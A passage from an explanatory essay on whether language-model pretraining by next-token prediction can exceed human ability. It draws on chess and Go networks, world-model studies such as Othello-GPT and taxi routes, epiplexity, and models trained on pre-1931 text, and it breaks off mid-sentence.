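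They then trained a transformer with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these estimates. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 intervals, and the network assigned a probability to each interval, much as a language model does to each possible next token. To play, the program ran the network on every legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It did not look further ahead, apart from small fixes such as consulting Stockfish when several moves seemed certain to win.

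The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have relied mainly on memory, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because they take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes or because the ratings of people and programs aren't comparable.

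The next table gives ratings from games between programs. Monroe and colleagues calculated their network's rating separately, but on a scale tied to the 2299 rating of Ruoss and colleagues' network.

| Program | What its network learned from | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million transformer | Stockfish's evaluations | No | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, value network | Its own games | No | 1992 |
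| AlphaZero | Its own games | Yes | 2470 |
| Leela, value network | Its own games | No | 2418 |
| Leela | Its own games | Yes | 2858 |
| Chessformer, value output | Leela's games against itself | No | 2466 |
| Stockfish, as used for the estimates | Evaluations by an earlier Stockfish | Yes | 2711 |

Without search, the network trained to predict Stockfish played better than AlphaZero's network and not much worse than Leela's. The networks differ in size and design, so their order means little, but prediction can produce a strong chess player. The same kind of training that makes Maia play like an amateur can make a network play like a grandmaster if the targets come from a better source.

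The network was rated about 400 points below Stockfish, and larger networks came closer but were still weaker. Ruoss and colleagues consider this method unlikely to do much better than the engine it learns from. Voting offers little help here because most of Stockfish's mistakes are probably systematic, and with only one engine, there are no other players to outvote them.

The type of training target mattered less than its source. In tests with a smaller network, a version trained to predict the value of every legal move solved 83% of chess puzzles, while one trained to predict only Stockfish's chosen move solved 66%. But evaluating every move also provides about 30 times as many training examples, and a comparison using equal amounts of data suggested that this explained most of the difference.

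Monroe and colleagues trained one basic design on human games to make Maia-3, which predicts human moves. They also trained it on the moves that Leela's search preferred, which produced one of the strongest chess networks that play without search. They found that the strength of the program supplying the games mattered far more than the kind of network that program used. The network trained on Leela's moves did not need to play any games itself, but Leela had already done the heavy computation needed to learn to win.

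### How well general language models play

A general language model learns chess from whatever games and commentary appear in its training text. When Ruoss and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the written record of the game to continue, it reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. Monroe and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 predicted 53.7% of human moves, more than the first two generations of Maia, although those networks were given only the current position. Predicting varied text therefore taught the model to play better than the average Lichess player and to predict people well, but it still played far worse than a chess engine.

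More capable models have not always played better. GPT-4 initially struggled to finish a game without an illegal move. *LLM CHESS* (2025) compared more than 50 models and rated o3 only 758 against engines at its low reasoning setting. Models in that test have to choose actions in a conversation instead of continuing a game record, which accounts for part of the difficulty and means the rating isn't directly comparable with 1755. Models have since improved a great deal, but o3 was already much better than GPT-3.5 at mathematics and programming, and that did not make it a good chess player.

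Training a language model specifically on chess improves its play. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games. They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters specifically for chess, and it played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. Small models may therefore be able to learn considerably more chess than general training teaches them. This fits the earlier arithmetic on rare skills, since chess makes up a tiny part of ordinary text.

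A high rating can also come from an engine inside the model. Princeton researchers released Queen, a chess model with 4 billion adjustable numbers, in October 2026. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen is rated 2697 but contains a network from Leela that is rated 2987 by itself. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The developers had trained it to put the engine's judgement into words, so its rating is not a fair estimate of what language models can do alone. But Queen's strength at chess clearly comes from Leela's self-play.

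### What winning adds to prediction

Suppose a network like Maia predicted amateurs' moves as well as possible. Its loss would be at the entropy floor, so more training on the same kind of games would not improve its predictions, even though much better chess is possible. Predicting every player that well might require great skill, but the predicted moves would still be amateurs' moves.

AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by predicting moves, but its targets improve as it does. If every human player has overlooked a good move, self-play can still discover it and make the network more likely to choose it. In these games, the human limit comes from using people's moves as targets, and self-play programs use prediction to get past it.

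The experiments are weaker evidence about training on text, because each chess or Go network learned a single game and so could not use something learned in one subject to do better in another.

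## Whether predicting everything builds general ability

The text that trains a language model covers tax law, cooking, chess and particle physics, and one network has to predict all of it. AlphaGo Zero's network only had to be good at Go, and it can't do anything else. On the estimate Branwen used, GPT-3 took about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, so the common claim that AlphaGo Zero used more is doubtful. Still, a factor of two is small compared with the difference in what the two systems can do, so a large amount of computation clearly doesn't produce general ability by itself. The comparison doesn't show what does, because the systems had different objectives as well as a different range of training material.

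### Shared methods or separate tricks

The argument for breadth is that a network has limited room, so learning many subjects favors methods they can share. Suppose a network could predict each of M subjects with a separate trick that takes up c of its adjustable numbers, or predict all of them with one shared method that takes up C. The tricks take up M × c in total, so the shared method takes less room once M is larger than C/c. If the method takes 50 times as much room as a trick, it saves room once the network learns more than 50 subjects. The shared method is also trained on more examples, because every subject that uses it supplies some, and the quantization model implies that networks learn the most widely useful skills first.

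In an early case from 2017, recounted in The New Atlantis, Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones as well as the best systems built for that purpose. Angry and happy reviews continue differently whatever the product is, so a single representation of mood helps predict all of them. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said more generally that a model that predicts the next token well must have grasped "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

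The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the same year that language models pick up statistics about words but are "incapable of understanding due to their lack of generative world models". A world model is an internal representation of whatever produces the data, such as the board behind a list of moves. On this rival view, a network collects many local rules, each of which works in the situations that produced it. Together, these rules look like understanding until a situation comes up that none of them covers.

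The two are hard to tell apart from the prediction loss, because both can predict familiar text well. Looking inside the network sometimes helps. Astral Codex Ten describes a study by Anthropic's researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a coiled curve in six dimensions, and in effect rotates such curves to compare that position with the length of the line. This method measures length and doesn't depend on which words tend to come before a line break, but it is only one small skill. For broader tests, researchers have mostly used artificial worlds in which they know all the rules.

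### How many tasks it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety it takes to push a network from separate tricks to a shared method. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network's prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs, x, and a result:

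y = w · x + noise

Here w · x means multiplying each input by the matching number in w and adding up the products. The network had to predict each result from the examples before it. The researchers varied M, the number of different lists in the training data, while keeping total training at 128 million sequences.

A network could do this in two ways. It could memorise the M lists and assume that the current task is one of them, giving each remembered list a weight of

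exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples so far) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w directly from the examples and works for lists it has never met. Take a simpler case with one input, and suppose that the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3. The prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 5 and an input of 2 gives 10. The memorising method settles on 3, the closer of the two, and predicts 30 for an input of 10. Ridge regression estimates w at 4.76 and predicts 47.6, close to the correct answer of 50.

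With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising method, nearly perfect on those tasks and poor on new ones. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression on new tasks. Training longer on the same tasks made the network rely more on memory when there were 16,384 or fewer, but made it better at new tasks when there were 32,768 or more.

This supports the argument from limited room, though with a complication. Memorising gives the lowest possible prediction loss on any fixed set of training tasks, so a network above the threshold did slightly worse on its training objective than it could have, and its general ability depended on that shortfall. Consistent with this, enlarging a small network raised the threshold, presumably because it had more room for memorised tasks, and penalising large weights lowered it. The number of tasks needed only roughly doubled each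 time the researchers doubled the number of inputs, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially.

However, all the tasks used the same formula, so a "new" task only changed the numbers. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. The experiment shows that a model can learn a general method for one family of problems from a finite variety of examples. It is much weaker evidence that skills carry over from one family to another.

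### Othello-GPT, a predictor with one subject

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only 60 tokens naming the squares, with no information about the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before. A version trained without any games beginning with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so the network wasn't relying only on memorised games.

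Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training a probe, a much smaller network that predicts what is on each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained Othello-GPT.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a changed disc on one square, then let the network finish its prediction. The predicted moves now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions measured against the same board. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play, which the network could not have seen in training.

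Later work strengthened this result. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, which left open how much of the board layout the probe was computing itself instead of reading from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simple linear probe is enough if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

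So prediction can produce a world model, at least in a small world with exact rules. But Othello-GPT's world model was limited by its data. The random games contained no strategy, so the network learned which moves are legal but nothing about which moves win. Although it learned only by predicting tokens, as GPT-3 did, it can do nothing outside its game, just like AlphaGo Zero. Othello-GPT is therefore better evidence than a comparison of GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero that a language model's range comes from the variety of its text. Prediction allows a model to learn from that variety, because any text can serve as training material, but the variety has to be in the text already.

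### A street map from taxi routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network could learn the streets of Manhattan from directions alone. The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The researchers trained three networks, one on the shortest routes between taxi pickups and drop-offs, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random routes. All three chose a legal turn almost 100% of the time.

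Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show that legal turns are a weak test. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers also prove that a network which allowed exactly the legal tokens after every possible sequence would have fully recovered the world that produced the data, but being right nearly every time does not guarantee this.

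They therefore used a harder test, based on the principle that two different routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations if the destination is the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained with simulated traffic scored 0.05, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random routes. Some streets ran east but were labelled northwest, and others crossed over neighbouring streets like flyovers. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

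Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the network trained on random routes, in which they found a largely accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity that the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. From the same activity, they could work out the next intersection for 89% of legal moves. When they edited the internal signal for the taxi's position, the network usually chose the turn that was right for the new position.

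According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes mistakes because it loses track of the taxi's position on its map. Its training routes began about 9 moves from their destination, while half of the test routes began more than 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another intersection can override it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at the other intersection but is illegal at the current one. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. This is convincing, because correcting the position signal would help little if the network didn't have a good map.

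The other two networks did much worse. The table combines results from both studies. To test detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the network's turns with random legal ones and checked whether the rest of the route was still valid.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 1% detours | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
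| Shortest | 2.9 million | 99% | 69% | 13% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 31 million | 96% | 52% | 17% |
| Random wanderings | 91 million | 99% | 99% | 99.6% |

The set of random routes was also the largest, so quantity may explain part of its advantage. But the routes with simulated traffic outnumbered the plain shortest routes by more than ten to one, and the map they produced was hardly better. Variety probably mattered more. Efficient routes cover only a small part of the routes a driver could take, and a network can predict them with rules that fail as soon as the taxi leaves the usual path. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, while one trained on random games did well.

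This is somewhat of a problem for language models, because most human text resembles the championship games more than the random ones. People write about sensible actions far more often than pointless ones, so their writing leaves out much of how the world responds to pointless actions.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted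 for more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits it had not seen.

The researchers then gave the network some further training to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a reference model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

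Part of the problem was how the network received its data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. The trained network therefore represented positions only imprecisely, and a network can't work out gravity without distances. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up.

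What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force of gravity only roughly. With just the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly. But the 100-position version predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two.

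Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's solution. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and Newton's law would have explained nothing more about this data. If the same network also had to predict tides, falling stones and planets that disturb each other's orbits, one law might well take up less of its capacity than a separate rule for each. Neither study tried such a mixture. They show that a network can predict very well in a narrow domain without learning the principle that would carry over to others, as one would expect if the argument from breadth is right.

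The 2025 study also includes an Othello experiment that fits the rival view better. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves and then to report the full board. The reported boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. The networks had kept the distinctions that matter for predicting the next token and lost many of the others. In another test, the researchers gave networks a small new task based on the board and checked whether they treated two move orders alike when both led to the same board. A transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 whether or not it had first learned to predict Othello moves. So a network can represent the board in a way that guides its predictions, as Li and colleagues found, and still benefit little from that representation on a new task.

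### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. Here an agent is anything that chooses actions based on a goal and what has happened so far, and a model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each result.

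The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent needs at least two actions. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the fridge", or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

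√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, so δ is 0.1. The error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and at most about 0.011 if it can handle goals with 5,001. Handling goals with more subgoals therefore requires a more accurate model.

The proof relies on which of two goals the agent chooses to pursue. For example, a stiff door might open on 70% of pushes. Before pushing it ten times, the agent must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If r is 6, a competent agent picks "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. If r is 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. We can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7. An agent that didn't have this information in some form would choose wrongly and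 fall below the required success rate.

This doesn't work for an agent that only needs to achieve something with its next action. To get through one of two doors in a single push, an agent only needs to know which door opens more often, and it should make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. A second theorem shows that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's choices, although those choices are optimal. Richens and colleagues note that a single long-term goal isn't enough to determine the full model either. An agent with one goal doesn't need knowledge that makes no difference to that goal. A Go program that only has to win is such an agent, and even a complete model of its environment would cover only Go.

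The assumptions are strict, but some can be relaxed. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The researchers could still recover a good model as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can see only part of their environment and to agents that can handle only a smaller range of goals.

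The theorem that a general agent must have a world model doesn't settle whether prediction builds general ability. A system with a world model may still not be a general agent, and training on varied text may produce neither. The taxi network, for example, had a good map and still made illegal turns. A base model also has no goals in the sense the theorem requires, since it only continues a text. But the theorem weakens the idea that a large enough collection of local tricks could replace a world model. If the tricks work for enough different goals with enough steps, the information in them amounts to a world model, whatever form it takes inside the network.

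### How even the ability of current models is

Current language models write proofs and large programs, but a model with such a wide range of abilities can still fail at simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

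The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged an estimated 86% on a stricter measure, which counts a group of four questions as right only if the model answers each one correctly four times in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98% on the first measure and 92% on the second.

Some of this drop is expected because a model must get all four variants right to succeed on a group. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a typical question correctly four times in a row. If failures on the four variants were unrelated, it would succeed on 0.938⁴, or about 77%, of groups. It succeeded on 80.5%, so failing one question was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others in its group. A model that lacked the underlying skill would tend to fail all four, so most of these failures look like lapses in a skill the model has.

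People make such lapses too. Individual participants answered 91% of the original questions in these groups correctly, fewer than the best models did, even though the selection of questions favoured people. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right. They did not ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so they did not measure how consistently people answer.

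The models' strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Across a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and following exact procedures, at 76%, and best on pictures, at 84%. The models did best on mathematics and procedures, at 98%, and worst on pictures, at 83%. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, made up 73% of all wrong answers, and more time to reason helped little with these. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low cut its success on whole groups from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in pictures.

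These models learned from images as well as text, and from rewards as well as prediction, so the test can't isolate what prediction contributed. Still, the pattern makes sense if models are better at tasks that their training material covers in detail. People write out their calculations and arguments at length, but hardly anyone describes how they counted the mugs on a table.

The test results also show a little evidence of the separate tricks that Marcus's side would predict. In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. The best models today make few errors of any kind on this test, so they seldom depend on having seen the same puzzle before, at least on questions this easy.

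## What a fixed body of text can teach, and what the model will write

The prediction loss doesn't cap a model's ability at the human level, but a model can learn only from the text it has, which may not contain enough evidence to work out things that none of its writers knew. Even if a model does work something out, it may not write it, because pretraining rewards it for predicting what people write, whether or not that is true.

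### Whether the text implies more than its authors knew

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that better prediction alone will not lead to superintelligence. As the loss on web text falls, a model's probabilities come closer to the true probabilities of web text. That text contains no superintelligent work, so fitting it more closely does not train the model to produce any. Millidge adds that a closer fit could even do harm, because a half-trained model might generalise beyond its text and then stop doing so as it learns the text's irregularities. Similarly, children who have learned the rule for the past tense say "goed" until they learn that people say "went".

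The pseudonymous writer janus had defended a more expansive view in a 2022 essay that proposed calling language models "simulators". On this view, a model can learn whatever all the texts together imply about the world that produced them, so it isn't limited to the ability of the best author. People sometimes make discoveries by combining texts to reach a conclusion that none of them states. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial supported the idea.

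It is less clear how far a predictor can go beyond its sources. janus's example is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict the next action in records labelled with the score that followed. A user then asks it for the actions that go with a high score. janus said it got top results after training on random actions, but it had done so only in a toy problem. Researchers found that when it was trained on records of simulated robots moving at random, it performed 4% as well as when the records included expert control. Random movements contain some evidence about how a robot works, but asking the network for a better score than the records usually show didn't make it good at controlling the robots.

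Millidge also points out that many explanations of the world can fit the same text. By 1911 astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts. The cause could have been unseen dust near the Sun, as the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had proposed, or a different law of gravity. Even a perfect reasoner with only the text of 1911 might not have been able to tell which was right. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse. The shift in the stars' positions was closer to the 1.75 arcseconds that Einstein's theory predicted than to the 0.87 from a Newtonian calculation. Experiments produce evidence that existing records lack, and a model can't perform experiments during pretraining.

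How much a fixed body of text limits a model depends on the subject. A new drug needs trials, however much its inventor has read, while a mathematical proof needs no new observations. Millidge's argument about fit is weaker as an argument about what a model can learn, because predicting text well may require abilities that its writers lacked. Millidge accepts that language models probably already contain some discoveries that nobody has got them to write down.

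### Whether computation can add information

A theorem in information theory seems to rule out learning more from a text than its sources put into it. Suppose a source W produces data X, and someone computes Y from X alone. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No calculation on an old star catalogue can reveal anything about the stars that the catalogue didn't already contain. A related theorem concerns K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. Applying a function f to x gives a result whose shortest program has a length of at most K(x) + K(f), plus a constant. Running a short program for a long time therefore adds almost nothing by this measure.

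The theorems are correct, but they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show why this assumption is misleading. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect play by checking every possible continuation. By the classical measure, perfect chess therefore contains hardly any information beyond the rules. But no computer could finish running that program. AlphaZero's network stores what it learned from its own games in tens of millions of adjustable numbers. For any player with limited time, this is new information, and it came from computation.

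Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers of this kind. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is its expected total prediction loss on the data, also in bits. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can learn. That program's loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer. A long string of repeated 01s has almost none of either. The output of a good random-number generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy, even if the generator is a short program, because nobody can find the pattern in a reasonable time.

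Greene calculated that the smallest Qwen3 model compresses news to 0.80 bits per byte, but that the figure rises to 4,801 if the compressed file must also contain the model's weights. An encoder can avoid storing the weights by describing how to reproduce the training. This gives a simple way to estimate epiplexity, as the area under the training curve and above the final loss. A model that improves a lot over a long period has absorbed a lot of structure. The area is small for trivial data, because the loss drops at once, and for pure noise, because the loss never drops.

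Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained networks to predict the final row from the starting row. The networks learned rule 15 almost immediately, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as they received more computation. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so the same amount of computation can create either structure worth learning or only noise.

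Predicting a sequence can require a method that its source never used, as with the list of products and their prime factors. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols using a table that gave, for each of eight symbols, the probabilities of the next symbol. The network received the sequence but only part of the table, so to predict well it had to estimate the missing entries from the symbols. The program never did this because it had the whole table. The network learned to do it and reached the lowest loss theoretically possible.

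The order of the text affects what a model learns, and a lower loss doesn't always mean that it has learned more. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Networks had a higher loss when the position came first, because they had to infer the moves that led to it. Yet after some further training, a network trained on this order was clearly better at judging which side was ahead than one trained with the moves first, and about as good at chess puzzles. Epiplexity was also higher for this order, but Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures only how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

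A fixed text still has a limit. If the loss follows the usual scaling law, a model with unlimited computation would extract from D tokens an estimated

S = (β / (1 − β)) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls as the amount of text grows. With the values Finzi and colleagues use for language, 0.285 and 1.49 billion, a trillion tokens would yield about 11 gigabytes of structure. Ten times as much text would yield only about five times as much. These figures are rough, and a more rigorous method usually gives estimates several times smaller. But they suggest that after some point, further computation on the same text would teach a model very little.

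The classical theorems therefore don't prove that a model can know only what the people who wrote its training text knew. But the AlphaZero example gives only limited support for scaling text prediction, because AlphaZero used computation to keep producing new games to learn from, while the text in pretraining stays the same.

### Models whose text stops at a date

One way to test what a text implies is to train a model only on writing from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a current model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work, especially when the question is indirectly connected to that knowledge. Researchers have therefore trained new models on old text.

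*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), its 260 billion tokens come from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers used older software to convert scanned pages to text, because newer AI systems can insert modern facts. In examples from The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie wrote that a second world war was unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

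*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this kind of surprise more systematically, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The loss of models trained on historical text begins to rise around their cut-off dates and stays higher for later events. This rise is expected and is little evidence of a limit on learning. The text of 1913 largely doesn't determine the course of the next century, so much of the extra loss may be part of the entropy floor. Discovering a law of nature is a fairer test, because the law held before anyone discovered it.

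The results for science have been mostly negative so far. 科技日报's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and included the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and often just imitated the language of old physics texts. Choosing those observations also gave the model a large hint, since a discoverer has to find out which facts matter.

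Successes also need careful checking. Levine's team found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents can have wrong dates and digital collections include later material. *A Language Model from 1913* warns that even a correct answer about an event before the cut-off may come from a later account that got into the training text.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed a more demanding version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A developer would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls this the Einstein Test. Hassabis intends it as a test of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, not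 of pretraining in particular. If a model passed after training with rewards, that would not show that prediction alone was enough. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because there is much less text from before 1911 than today's leading models learn from. Even talkie's 260 billion tokens are far fewer than the trillions that developers now use.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects language models to fail such tests for a deeper reason. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that they lack a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a new explanation, which Einstein needed to develop general relativity. In Zahavy's view, Einstein had too few observations for induction, which finds general rules in many observations. Nor could Einstein have reached the theory's basic principles by deduction, which draws consequences from premises, because those principles were the premises.

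The shortage of observations is a strong reason not to expect this discovery from prediction alone. Knowing general relativity would have helped a model predict little in the text of 1911 beyond some figures for Mercury's orbit, so training would have done almost nothing to push it toward the theory. Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of inventing explanations is much stronger, and recent mathematics makes it harder to defend. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the study in which a network predicted orbits without finding Newton's law, told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance. The system had introduced some small new abstractions, though it also relied on ideas already in the literature.

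VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes larger results that followed over ten days in November, when AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems. People still chose the questions and supplied the initial strategies. Systems built on language models can therefore go well beyond what anyone had written. But developers train current models with rewards as well as prediction, and computers can check proofs, so we can't tell from these results how far the text alone would have taken the models.

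### What a perfect predictor writes

Suppose a base model has worked out the solution to a famous open problem, and a user types "The solution to this open problem is". People who have written such words about an unsolved problem have gone on to say that nobody has found it, or have offered a guess or a mistaken proof. A perfect predictor gives each continuation the probability that it has in the text. It would give the true solution almost no probability, because almost nobody would have written it there, and training would penalize the model for giving it more.

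Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a character less able than she is. If she speaks fluent French, for instance, she might play a tourist who speaks it badly. Her knowledge may help her make convincing mistakes, but the audience can't judge her French from the performance. A base model's poor answer likewise doesn't settle whether the model knows enough to give a better one. It may be imitating a less knowledgeable writer, or it may know no more than the average writer does.

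Sampling at a low temperature, which favors likelier tokens, can remove mistakes that differ from writer to writer. It doesn't help here, because the likeliest continuation is a statement that nobody has solved the problem. According to Millidge, training on examples of questions and answers has a similar weakness, because the model learns to predict a character who answers questions but isn't omniscient. Asked for the solution to alignment, this character would probably reply that alignment is a difficult problem with no agreed solution.

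A predictor gives some probability to statements that nobody has written, and any discovery must be among them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) estimates this probability with the Good–Turing method, which uses the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If 200 out of 1,000 recorded facts appear only once, about 20% of further facts from the same source should be new, and a model whose probabilities match the source must assign some probability to them. However, most unseen statements that sound plausible are false. The paper places discoveries on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and proves that even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from a model's fabrications. A user therefore can't rely on a model's low prediction loss on existing text to decide which new statements to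 believe.

### What a prompt can change

A prompt tells the model what kind of document it is continuing. The probability of a correct solution is a sum over the kinds of document that might begin this way:

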